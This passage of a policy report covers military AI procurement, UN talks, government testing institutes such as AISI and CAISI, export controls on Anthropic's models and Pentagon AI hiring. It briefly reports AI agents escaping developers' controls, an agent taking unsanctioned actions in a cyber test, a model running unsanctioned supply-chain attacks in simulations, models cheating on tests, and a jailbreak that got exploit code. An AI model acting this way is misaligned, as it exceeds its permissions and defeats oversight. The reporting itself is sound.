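All five questions can have good answers even if the product is poor. A buyer also has to decide whether to believe the supplier's performance claims, and publicity for military AI tends to stress speed and scale over accuracy. A foreign ministry that had heard only how many targets Maven can process would have no reason to look for its less flattering accuracy figures. "Combat-proven" is also a weak claim if it means only that an army used the system in a war, because the army may not have counted the system's mistakes or may have kept the count secret.

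The terms suppliers use can mislead. In UNIDIR's exercise, participants said that if a screen shows a "success rate", the user needs to know how the supplier defined it and which data the supplier used. Buyers need the same information when a brochure quotes a success rate. Success could mean that the software noticed a vehicle, that it identified the vehicle correctly, or that a missile hit the location the software gave for the vehicle. An official with no technical training can ask which of these the company means, who ran the test, where, and how many false alarms there were, and vague answers are a reason to delay the purchase.

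Checking a company's accuracy figure takes more resources, but a state can do it without an AI industry. Suppose a company says that its system finds 95 per cent of rocket launchers. A small army films launchers on its own terrain in 60 separate clips, and the system misses nine. If the claim were true for that terrain, nine or more misses would happen only about three times in a thousand such trials, so the army can reject the claim with some confidence. The test requires a statistician for an afternoon, soldiers who know what is in each clip, and the supplier's permission to run it before the army pays. Testing for false alarms takes more footage, mostly of ordinary traffic, and the army has to choose the clips fairly.

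Afina recommends that future summits give companies space to demonstrate products that follow responsible AI principles. Officials from states with few experts could learn a lot from these demonstrations, but the companies would choose what to show. Buyers would learn more if they could bring their own test material.

### From resolutions to meetings

Few diplomats work on military AI full time, and a small foreign ministry may have one person covering it along with several other subjects. The United Nations talks depend on what such people can contribute.

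States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The UN General Assembly took up other military uses of AI in December 2024, when it adopted resolution 79/239, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. The resolution asked the secretary-general to collect states' views on these uses. Only 31 member states sent any, compared with 73 that had replied to a similar request about autonomous weapons earlier in 2024. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, read this as a sign that states have more capacity to address autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them. The second explanation may account for much of the difference, because a ministry could answer the older question from papers it had already written, but would need someone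 who understands targeting software to write a first paper on it.

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. The resolution affirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system, including its sale and procurement, and recognises a need to narrow the AI divide between developed and developing countries. It also convenes a three-day "informal exchange" in Geneva in June 2026.

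Before that exchange came the third REAIM summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, five months later than first planned. REAIM summits bring in companies and researchers as well as governments, and the documents they produce are not binding. In the 2025 consultations, states explained why they had or had not endorsed the documents from the first two summits, in 2023 and 2024. Many of the obstacles had little to do with the text:

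- Some states had no national policy on military AI to compare the document with.
- Some had no ministry with clear responsibility for the subject, and invitations to two ministries at once had caused friction between them.
- Officials changed posts, and their successors did not know what the government had already agreed to.
- A few delegations saw the 2024 text only at the summit, too late for approval at home.
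- Others had trouble with visas or with working in English.

These failures reflect a lack of capacity, though a ministry could fix several of them without hiring an AI expert. But some states had deliberate reasons for not endorsing a document. Latin American and Caribbean governments objected to the 2024 text's mention of nuclear weapons, which they feared might legitimise the weapons, and wanted more emphasis on preventing risks. States in several regions also preferred to negotiate inside the UN, partly because they could not afford to send people to every forum.

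The UN exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta) describes strong attendance by governments from all regions over thirteen sessions, but the United States, Israel and most of the big technology companies that supply armed forces did not actively take part. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend at all, although it had joined UNIDIR's Geneva consultation a year earlier. Systems like Maven were on the agenda, so delegates were discussing American targeting software with no one from the US government present and, apparently, little help from the companies that make it.

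The programme included the gap in capacity between advanced military powers and other states. Companies received little attention, as Joris and colleagues complain. They work for the human rights groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, which want states to regulate suppliers more strictly, but their observation matters for buyers too. If the talks deal only with what states owe each other, they will do little to help a government that can't get test results from its supplier.

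Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, Klare reports, and the participants agreed on little except to talk again. In the autumn the UN adopted a third Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026).

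On 20 October 2026 the head of UNIDIR, Robin Geiss, announced a new forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) noted that he was vague about exactly what it would do. The forum belongs to a centre on AI, peace and security that UNIDIR had set up that summer with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The United States and Russia were therefore willing to fund research and discussion, even though both had voted against resolution 80/58. UNIDIR is also writing voluntary guidelines for companies. Khotcholava's *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (2026) argues that companies' early design choices shape military AI long before anyone deploys it.

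Bringing companies into the talks could give small states some of the information they lack, but companies may also use their superior knowledge to steer the rules. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) examines this risk. Diplomats with no engineers to advise them are more exposed to it, because they can't tell whether a requirement that a company calls impossible is merely expensive. UNIDIR's technology programme, which produced Afina's report on the consultations, receives support from Microsoft and seven governments. The report discloses this and doesn't appear to favour the company.

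### Expertise and great-power reluctance

Argüello believes that weak expertise limits what small states can achieve. In her view, a state needs legal, technical and policy skills as well as a place in the talks to take a real part in governing military AI, and a state without those skills has less bargaining power with suppliers and less say in the rules. Many states in the UNIDIR consultations similarly named poor coordination between their own ministries as a main obstacle to doing more internationally.

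Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think that the June exchange could lead to a single permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance to make rules together and the patchwork of existing initiatives will make this difficult. More technical expertise in small states would not solve either problem.

The talks on autonomous weapons are a good test of the two views because they have gone on long enough for states to learn the subject. In 2023, fourteen states, including Sierra Leone, Guatemala and the Philippines, submitted a draft treaty protocol. By September 2025, 42 parties to the convention had said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on a text the group had been working on. States without large AI industries could therefore draft rules and build a coalition around them.

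The group works by consensus, so a few states can block what the others want. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that in the last 15 hours of negotiations in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats deleted wording that would have required AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. In November the parties committed to developing regulations by 2028 (Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). CNA's article of the same title (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and noted that it left open whether the rules would be binding.

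The evidence on treaties therefore supports Vestner and Cleobury. The small states did not lose the deleted words through ignorance. Buyers could have cited those words when asking a supplier to prove that its weapon was reliable.

Expertise matters more where consensus is not required. The 167 states that voted for resolution 80/58 can pass another one over American and Russian objections, but they need someone who knows what to put in it. A model contract clause that entitles a buyer to false-alarm rates by terrain would help it much more in a negotiation than a request for "transparency". UNIDIR or a regional organisation could write such clauses without the great powers' consent. Buyers could also tell each other which terms a supplier has already accepted, as GAO wants American agencies to do, unless confidentiality agreements forbid it, which their lawyers can check before the next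 contract.

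## Government institutes that test commercial AI models

A ministry without engineers can also use tests that another government has run. Britain and the United States each have a public institute that tests frontier models, often before release. Armed forces use versions of the same models, but neither government set up its institute to advise military buyers.

### The two institutes

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Critics thought it might slow innovation or repeat work that companies were already doing, according to Eastern Eye. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, reported in February 2024 that it had hired leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford University, recruited 23 researchers and begun testing models before release.

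Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority use of public supercomputers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

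Ordinary civil-service pay would not attract many such people. In job advertisements from 2025, AISI offered its most senior researchers about £145,000, more than half as an allowance on top of the normal salary for the grade. AI companies pay much more, but AISI can offer researchers the chance to examine several companies' models before release.

The American institute opened as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI, but most documents from 2026 use the previous name. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and argued that this was too little. Most of the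 leading AI companies are American, but Britain's AISI has nearly six times as much money at $1.30 to the pound, though the two sums may not cover the same costs. Federal rules also cap most civil-service salaries at just under $200,000.

### How a pre-release test works

CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. They cover tests before and after a model's release, according to CIO Dive. Both institutes test for hacking ability.

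The developer gives testers access to a nearly finished model, usually through an API. American testers also receive versions without safeguards, according to HPCwire's *Commerce's CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Testing Pacts*. Testers need the version without safeguards to find out what the model can do, and the version with safeguards to find out how hard a user must work to make it do those things.

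The testers then build a task, such as a simulated company network with a file hidden on one machine. They give the model a command line and tell it to fetch the file. Software records every command and checks whether the model succeeded. AISI has published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so that other researchers can use it.

Testers need many runs to catch a rare success, just as they do to catch a simulated weapon's rare wrong attacks. If a model breaks into the network in 2 per cent of its attempts, ten runs have only an 18 per cent chance of revealing that it can. The failures matter very little to an attacker who can make thousands of attempts. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI has since released a tool that stops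 a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the saved computing power where results are still uncertain.

Someone also has to read the test records, because a model can score well by cheating, for instance by finding the answer online, or score badly because a tool in the simulation was broken.

Testers then try to get past the model's safeguards by phrasing requests so that it helps with something it should refuse, a technique known as a jailbreak. They send their findings to the company, which decides whether to fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead. Officials may also receive the results.

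The tests themselves carry some risk, because testers ask a capable model to carry out attacks. The AI Security Institute has published a report on an incident in which an AI agent took unsanctioned actions during a routine cyber test. In October 2026 the institute described how it had tightened the security of its test systems and what it still had to do.

### What the institutes cannot demand

The institutes test what a company gives them. Neither can order a company to submit a model, allow another week of testing or hand over its training data, and neither can stop a release. AISI says that its work with companies gives it privileged access to the way they develop models, so it probably sees much more than the public does, though the companies decide how much.

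Models that a company uses only internally are particularly hard to examine. After several AI agents escaped their developers' controls in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal institute LawAI said that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient". He wanted compulsory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents and more government knowledge of how companies use their models internally.

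The institutes can test models with published weights without anyone's permission. CAISI has evaluated several models from DeepSeek, whose products the PLA requests by name, and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, after its release in June 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists searching for backdoors in adversaries' systems among the institute's duties. Such searches are useful to any ministry considering a free Chinese model.

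### What a military buyer learns

AISI's published research areas include cyber misuse, human control over AI and the resilience of society, but not weapons or targeting. It exists to keep the public safe and to inform policymakers in Britain and allied governments, who may include defence officials. CAISI has closer formal ties to the military. It leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also coordinates with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests. In November 2024 it formed a task force on national security testing, whose members included the CDAO and the National Security Agency (NSA).

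Results can therefore reach both defence ministries. But neither institute's description of its work gives a ministry a right to the results or requires an armed force to wait for them before installing a model. A smaller ally's procurement officer may see only what the institutes publish.

The tests would answer some of the questions of the invented ministry that wanted to find rocket launchers:

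| What the buyer wants to know | What an institute's test adds |
|---|---|
| Could an enemy use this model for cyberattacks? | A good deal, since both institutes test for this |
| Can a user talk the model out of its safeguards? | An answer for the version tested, though a military version may have different safeguards |
| Might the model take steps that nobody asked for? | Evidence from simulations, which may not resemble a military network |
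| Is the new version worse than the last? | Scores on the institute's own tasks, if it tested both versions |
| How many tractors will the system flag as launchers? | Nothing |

The institutes mostly ask what a malicious user could do with a model, while an army wants to know how well it works for its own soldiers. If a model scores badly at finding weaknesses in software, the public has less to fear from criminals who use it, but the same score makes it a poor choice for a military unit that wants to protect its own network.

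Tests of a model's conduct are more useful to an army. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack tampers with software that others will install. A commander who planned to let the model act on its own on a military network would have good reason to restrict its permissions first. The result does not measure how often such attacks would happen on that network, and software added by a supplier could raise or lower that rate.

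An institute usually tests the developer's model before a defence contractor builds it into a larger system, so the ministry would still have to run its own farmland trial. CAISI seems to accept this division of work. The General Services Administration said that it and CAISI planned guidelines and checklists that other agencies could use to judge AI tools for their own missions.

### Early access under the June order

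President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gave American intelligence officials a larger role in testing AI models. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and the White House wanted to see such models earlier.

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it ahead of the public. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and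 Security Executive Order* (2026).

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, drew attention to the choice of the NSA, an intelligence agency, over the civilian NIST. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so test results go directly into the Pentagon. The order also lets officials decide when to share the results with the developer, so the government could know more about how a model scored than the company that made it.

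The classified test covers only hacking. Except for troops who work on networks, it will not help the Pentagon much in meeting Hegseth's demand that troops receive new models within thirty days of public release.

Trump's order explicitly rules out requiring a licence to release a model, but ten days later the Commerce Department showed that it did not need such a requirement.

### The order that withdrew two models

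Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could receive either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A contributor to the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out that it is legally unsettled whether a company "exports" anything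 when a foreigner types a question and an AI model replies.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's engineers tried the same task on eight other models, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, attackers could get elsewhere anything the order kept from them. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the flaw, but anyone with access to those models, including CAISI, could check the claim.

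Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests than before. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, and access returned on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

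CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, so officials could have consulted its testers, but Anthropic's account doesn't make clear whether anyone did before the letter went out. The company also observed that governments and developers have no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Without one, expert testers can confirm that a safeguard failed, but officials still have to guess whether the failure justifies withdrawing a product worldwide.

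Foreign armed forces can see from the episode which governments bind the supplier, one of the questions Argüello raises. A ministry in Warsaw or Seoul that had built a system on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model that Friday, regardless of its contract.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default, as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. The administration approved a broad release in July.

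### A framework that nobody outside can read

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, objects that a president could secretly favour some companies over others. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a commentator at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had similarly called the arrangement an involuntary licensing regime. Axios' *AI+ Government* described American policy as a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

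The administration has a fair argument for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass and adversaries could learn what worries the NSA. That argument doesn't apply to the rules, such as which models are covered and how long a review may last. Even the Center for American Progress, which distrusts the administration, accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to a power without published limits or court review.

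Allies have another reason to want the framework's text. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's article, asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose the early access that much of its work depends on, even if it has good relations with the companies.

### What California and New York require

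State laws require companies to report some of what they know. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, the area Arnold wanted governments to know more about. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

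Unlike a testing agreement, which a company can leave, these duties are mandatory. But the states learn much less than the institutes do, because they receive only the company's own description of its tests and cannot query the model before release. A good law could require companies to report and give public testers the right to check what they report.

Little of this information would help a defence ministry. SB 53 deals with catastrophes, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If an update doubled the number of tractors that a targeting system mistook for launchers, the developer would not have to report this to California. Published frameworks are still worth reading before a purchase, because a buyer can ask why a company has not offered the army a test that it promises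 in public.

Congress may weaken the state laws. In June the law firm Pillsbury described a draft from members of both parties that would set up a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws.

### Can the testers stay independent?

Institutes that hire from AI companies and need their permission to work may start to see things as the companies do, a problem known as regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery. A tester may hope to return to an AI company, or a director may soften a report because a harsh one could lead the company to deny the institute access to its next model. Anthropic has offered government testers a large allocation of computing power and the help of its own staff, who would work beside them. CAISI would find it hard to refuse such help on its budget, but accepting would make it depend on a company it is testing for part of its capacity.

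CAISI also has a promotional role. It is the industry's main point of contact in the government and is charged with protecting American technology from "burdensome" foreign regulation. Anthropic quoted CAISI's favourable view of its safeguards in a product announcement, where this served as an endorsement, whether or not the praise was deserved.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting the scale for judging jailbreaks that was missing in June. They know the subject best, and their draft is sensible. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. But if governments adopt the scale, the companies will have written the test for when a government may intervene against them. An article in Just Security on the June order likewise advised readers to look at how voluntary rules give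 power to industry and the White House together.

The best argument for hiring from the companies is that the work needs people who have built such models, and most of them have worked there. Without them, an institute would be independent but easily misled. AISI has also published findings unfavorable to its partners, including the one about GPT-6 Astra, and has reported a failure of its own. This is evidence against capture, though outsiders can't know how many findings an institute has withheld.

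In the United States, companies also depend on the government. A company that needs the Commerce Department's goodwill to sell its models abroad has a strong reason to cooperate with the department's testers. AISI has no such leverage over American companies, so a legal right to test models sold in Britain would make it more independent than a ban on hiring from industry would.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

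Governments have had their own experts in cryptography, the mathematics of codes, for generations. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ invented public-key encryption, which online shopping now depends on, several years before academics published the idea. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997. The NSA has also long employed mathematicians to work on codes, and it sets the encryption rules for the most sensitive American networks.

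On 2 December 2026, a month before an existing deadline, the NSA urged operators of those networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to resist future quantum computers (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Over the next three days it emerged that the NSA had done so because researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption now in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They also withheld the dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot judge how promptly they told the government.

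Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said there was no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 30 November, Anthropic had published separate research describing a theoretical quantum attack on the newer encryption methods. Within two days, the NCSC told organisations that this research was no reason to change their plans (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

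State expertise made these quick judgments possible, but it also helped that a mathematician can check the argument for a claimed attack, or run the attack, without the company's training data or model. Nobody can check in the same way whether a language model will behave well in a war. The shift to quantum-safe methods was also well under way, having begun around 2016, according to The Information's *NSA Advises Immediate Switch to Post-Quantum Cryptography After AI Findings*. Whitehouse said that such encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. The NSA could therefore tell people what to switch to, whereas the Pentagon had no replacement ready when it decided to stop using Claude.

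The NCSC needed access as much as skill. Its mathematicians could check the discovery only because its American partner had told it about the discovery through classified channels. Most states have neither a partner who would share such information nor mathematicians who could check it.

If Whitehouse is right that the discovery was new, the government experts had missed weaknesses that were there all along. An earlier case suggests that AI can find such weaknesses faster than specialists. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Experts had reviewed HAWK for over two years, and the Mythos Preview model found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher in charge was not a specialist in that kind of cryptography and mostly managed the project, according to The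 Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. The NSA and GCHQ can still judge such a result when a company brings it to them, but they will need models as good as the companies' unreleased ones to look for the next.

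## Recruiting and training in the American and British forces

GCHQ and the NSA could judge the encryption discovery because they had employed mathematicians for decades. No armed force has had that long to build up experts in frontier models, so the American and British forces are hiring some from industry and training people they already have. The main American schemes supply different things:

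| Scheme | What it supplies | Size | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil training | Basic AI skills for all staff | 50,000 sign-ups by June 2026 | Live sessions and on-demand lessons |
| 49B, the Army's AI officer specialty | Career specialists | Target unclear at launch | A permanent career field |
| War Force | Software engineers from industry | "Hundreds" planned | Two years, extendable to four |
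| Detachment 201 | Senior advisers from technology companies | Seven by June 2026 | Part-time |

### Teaching everyone to use AI

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI models, in December 2025. DefenseScoop reported that a pop-up message announcing it made people in one senior Army official's office wonder whether someone had hacked their computers. Hegseth then told all staff to "login, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", and several of them found the order too vague.

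Even so, AI use at the Pentagon grew quickly. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI, up from 80,000 in December (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). Fortune (2026) noted that this was less than half the staff, and that nobody had yet shown whether the staff's AI-assisted work was any good.

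Training has grown more slowly than use. When the portal opened, the Department of War promised free training sessions to "build confidence in using AI". By June, 50,000 people had signed up for the sessions, about one for every thirty portal users, and there was a waiting list. Others may have learned from their own service or from colleagues. By September, the department was offering live and on-demand lessons for each tool on the portal, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

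The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes one training workshop, at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma, where instructors showed staff how to build an "agent", in this case a small assistant that answers questions from one official document, such as the rules on uniforms. The article quotes Josh Marcuse, a director at Google's public-sector business, praising such practical sessions. Google made the first model on the portal and gains when more people use it, so the department needs someone else to teach staff when not to use it.

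A mistake on a question about uniforms does little harm. Michael compared the rules for AI with those for a web browser, stressing that he meant the average employee, not troops at Central Command. But he also cited a yearly report to Congress that used to take staff 200 hours and now takes five. Staff spent some of those 200 hours reading the documents behind the report. An official who has not read them will have trouble noticing what the model left out, a problem that browsers do not cause.

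The services have added their own requirements. Every Marine, including reservists, must finish a basic AI course by the end of 2026, according to Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026). The National Guard leaves the training to each state, its association, NGAUS, reported. In Pennsylvania, for instance, teachers from the Army War College gave a two-day course in February 2026, partly on where AI can responsibly improve planning and staff work (Smith, 2026, *AI education enhances workforce productivity*). That material is closer than a lesson on building agents to what an officer needs in order to question a system.

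The department is still deciding what all its personnel should know about AI. In November it made AI a "fundamental requirement" in training its cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). On 7 December, a year after GenAI.mil opened, the board responsible for training in defence intelligence was still working on some "very basic" requirements (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*).

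### Careers for specialists

The US Army created an officer specialty in AI and machine learning, known as 49B, on 31 October 2025. Officers with at least a few years of service could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026, and those selected were to transfer by 1 October. DefenseScoop (2025) could not establish how many officers the Army wanted, but reported that the Army was also considering including warrant officers, who are technical specialists. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* says only that the Army will introduce the field in phases.

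The Army can now look up which officers hold the specialty, which solves one small problem that GAO identified. The specialty may also keep some people who would otherwise have had to leave technical work to be promoted. How much it helps with oversight will depend on where the Army assigns these officers. An AI officer on a commander's staff can build tools for the unit, while one in a test office can find out whether a supplier's tool works. The Army will have few of them to divide between the two at first.

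The Marine Corps is creating a similar career for enlisted Marines, who will build and maintain software in units deployed abroad. Its Software Factory, which began as a trial, became part of a new Digital Operations Group in December 2026 (Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps Software Factory transitions into new Digital Operations Group*). Deeper training reaches far fewer Marines than the basic course, which the service is giving to all its members. The U.S. Marine Corps' *2026.1 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Selection Results* (2025) names two Marines for a fellowship with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and five for one at the Naval Postgraduate School.

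### Two-year recruits from industry

The Pentagon launched War Force in June 2026 to get engineers faster than it can train them. It runs the scheme with the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, and applications closed on 10 July. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* speaks of attracting "hundreds of highly qualified applicants", but a defence official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire ‘hundreds’ of software engineers for 2-year tours* that the plan was to hire hundreds. The government also wants at least 1,000 engineers for Tech Force, a similar programme for all federal agencies.

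The Pentagon appears able to fund technical staff when it wants them. Tech Force pays $150,000 to $200,000 a year, and officials expected War Force to resemble it. At those rates, salaries for every hundred recruits would cost $15 million to $20 million a year, at least as much as the operating budget of CAISI, the American testing institute.

It wants these recruits mainly to build things. OPM asks for engineers who can install frontier AI and other new technology, write reliable software and work inside military units. These engineers could also read a supplier's test report, which would make their units harder to mislead, but the announcement does not mention testing or oversight. The defence official said that the CDAO was using War Force "extensively" to carry out Hegseth's AI strategy. The same office expected to leave seven of its ten Responsible AI posts empty.

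Defense News' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* notes that the recruitment came after the department's workforce fell by nearly 11 per cent. Hundreds of programmers can't replace the people who left, many of whom did different work.

A two-year term is also short. Recruits need a Secret or Top Secret clearance. If a recruit waits six months for it and then spends three months learning the unit's data, she has fifteen months left for useful work. Someone else must then maintain whatever she built. The job listing allows extensions up to a total of four years, which would give her much more time.

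The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* suggests that agencies exchange staff with companies and let people who finish their Tech Force term take permanent government jobs without competing again. It also notes that Tech Force is mainly for people early in their careers. They may be excellent programmers, but few will have trained a frontier model.

Many companies have promised Tech Force engineers "paths" to jobs afterwards. An engineer who returns to industry will know what the military needs, and one who comes from industry knows which questions a supplier would rather not be asked. But an engineer whose unit asks her to judge a possible employer's product has the same conflict of interest as a tester at one of the institutes. Building software for the unit doesn't create that conflict, so the arrangement suits the jobs that War Force advertises better than it would suit testing.

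### Executives in uniform

On 13 June 2025 the U.S. Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, formerly its chief research officer. None needed a military background. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes the four as part-time senior advisers who will help find technical solutions to complex problems.

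Three more executives joined on 10 June 2026: Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, who helped found Facebook's AI research laboratory (careers from Baker, *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit*). The Navy plans to commission executives too, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*.

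The Army says the first four influenced work on munitions supply data, investment in the defence industry, autonomous systems and defence against drones. It gave no details, and when DefenseScoop (2026) asked for them, a spokesperson repeated the list. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the advice was good or whether the Army would have done the same without it.

Critics worry more about whom the advice serves. The four would not recuse themselves from their companies' business with the Pentagon, according to *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). The Democracy Defenders Fund, a watchdog group, asked the department to investigate whether the appointments broke conflict-of-interest law (Briefly's *Tech execs from companies chasing defense contracts are now Army officers*). It feared that the executives might influence contracts or pass inside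 information to their employers. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* points out that the question became more pressing with the second group because its members' companies hold defence contracts worth billions of dollars.

The Army relies on a firewall between the officers' military work and their civilian jobs. When the unit began, The Wall Street Journal reported that its officers could not share information with their companies or work on projects that might profit themselves or their employers. These rules are compatible with the refusal to recuse, because an executive may still sell to the Pentagon in his civilian job as long as he avoids related projects in uniform.

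A firewall of this kind works better for particular contracts than for general advice, which is what the Army says it wants. If Palantir's technology chief persuaded a general that the Army should license software rather than write its own, Palantir would probably benefit, even if he had never worked on any of the company's contracts. His advice might also be right. The general could check it with engineers on his own staff, but if he has nobody else to ask, he has to judge it by the adviser's reputation.

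The executives know things the Army does not, including how technology companies price their products, what they disclose to large customers and which contract terms they would accept if pressed. But an executive still employed by a supplier has little reason to explain how to bargain with it. Someone who had left the industry and sold their shares could say more.

Each officer serves about 120 hours a year, according to The Wall Street Journal, so all seven together would supply 840 hours, less than half of one full-time job.

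### The British inquiry

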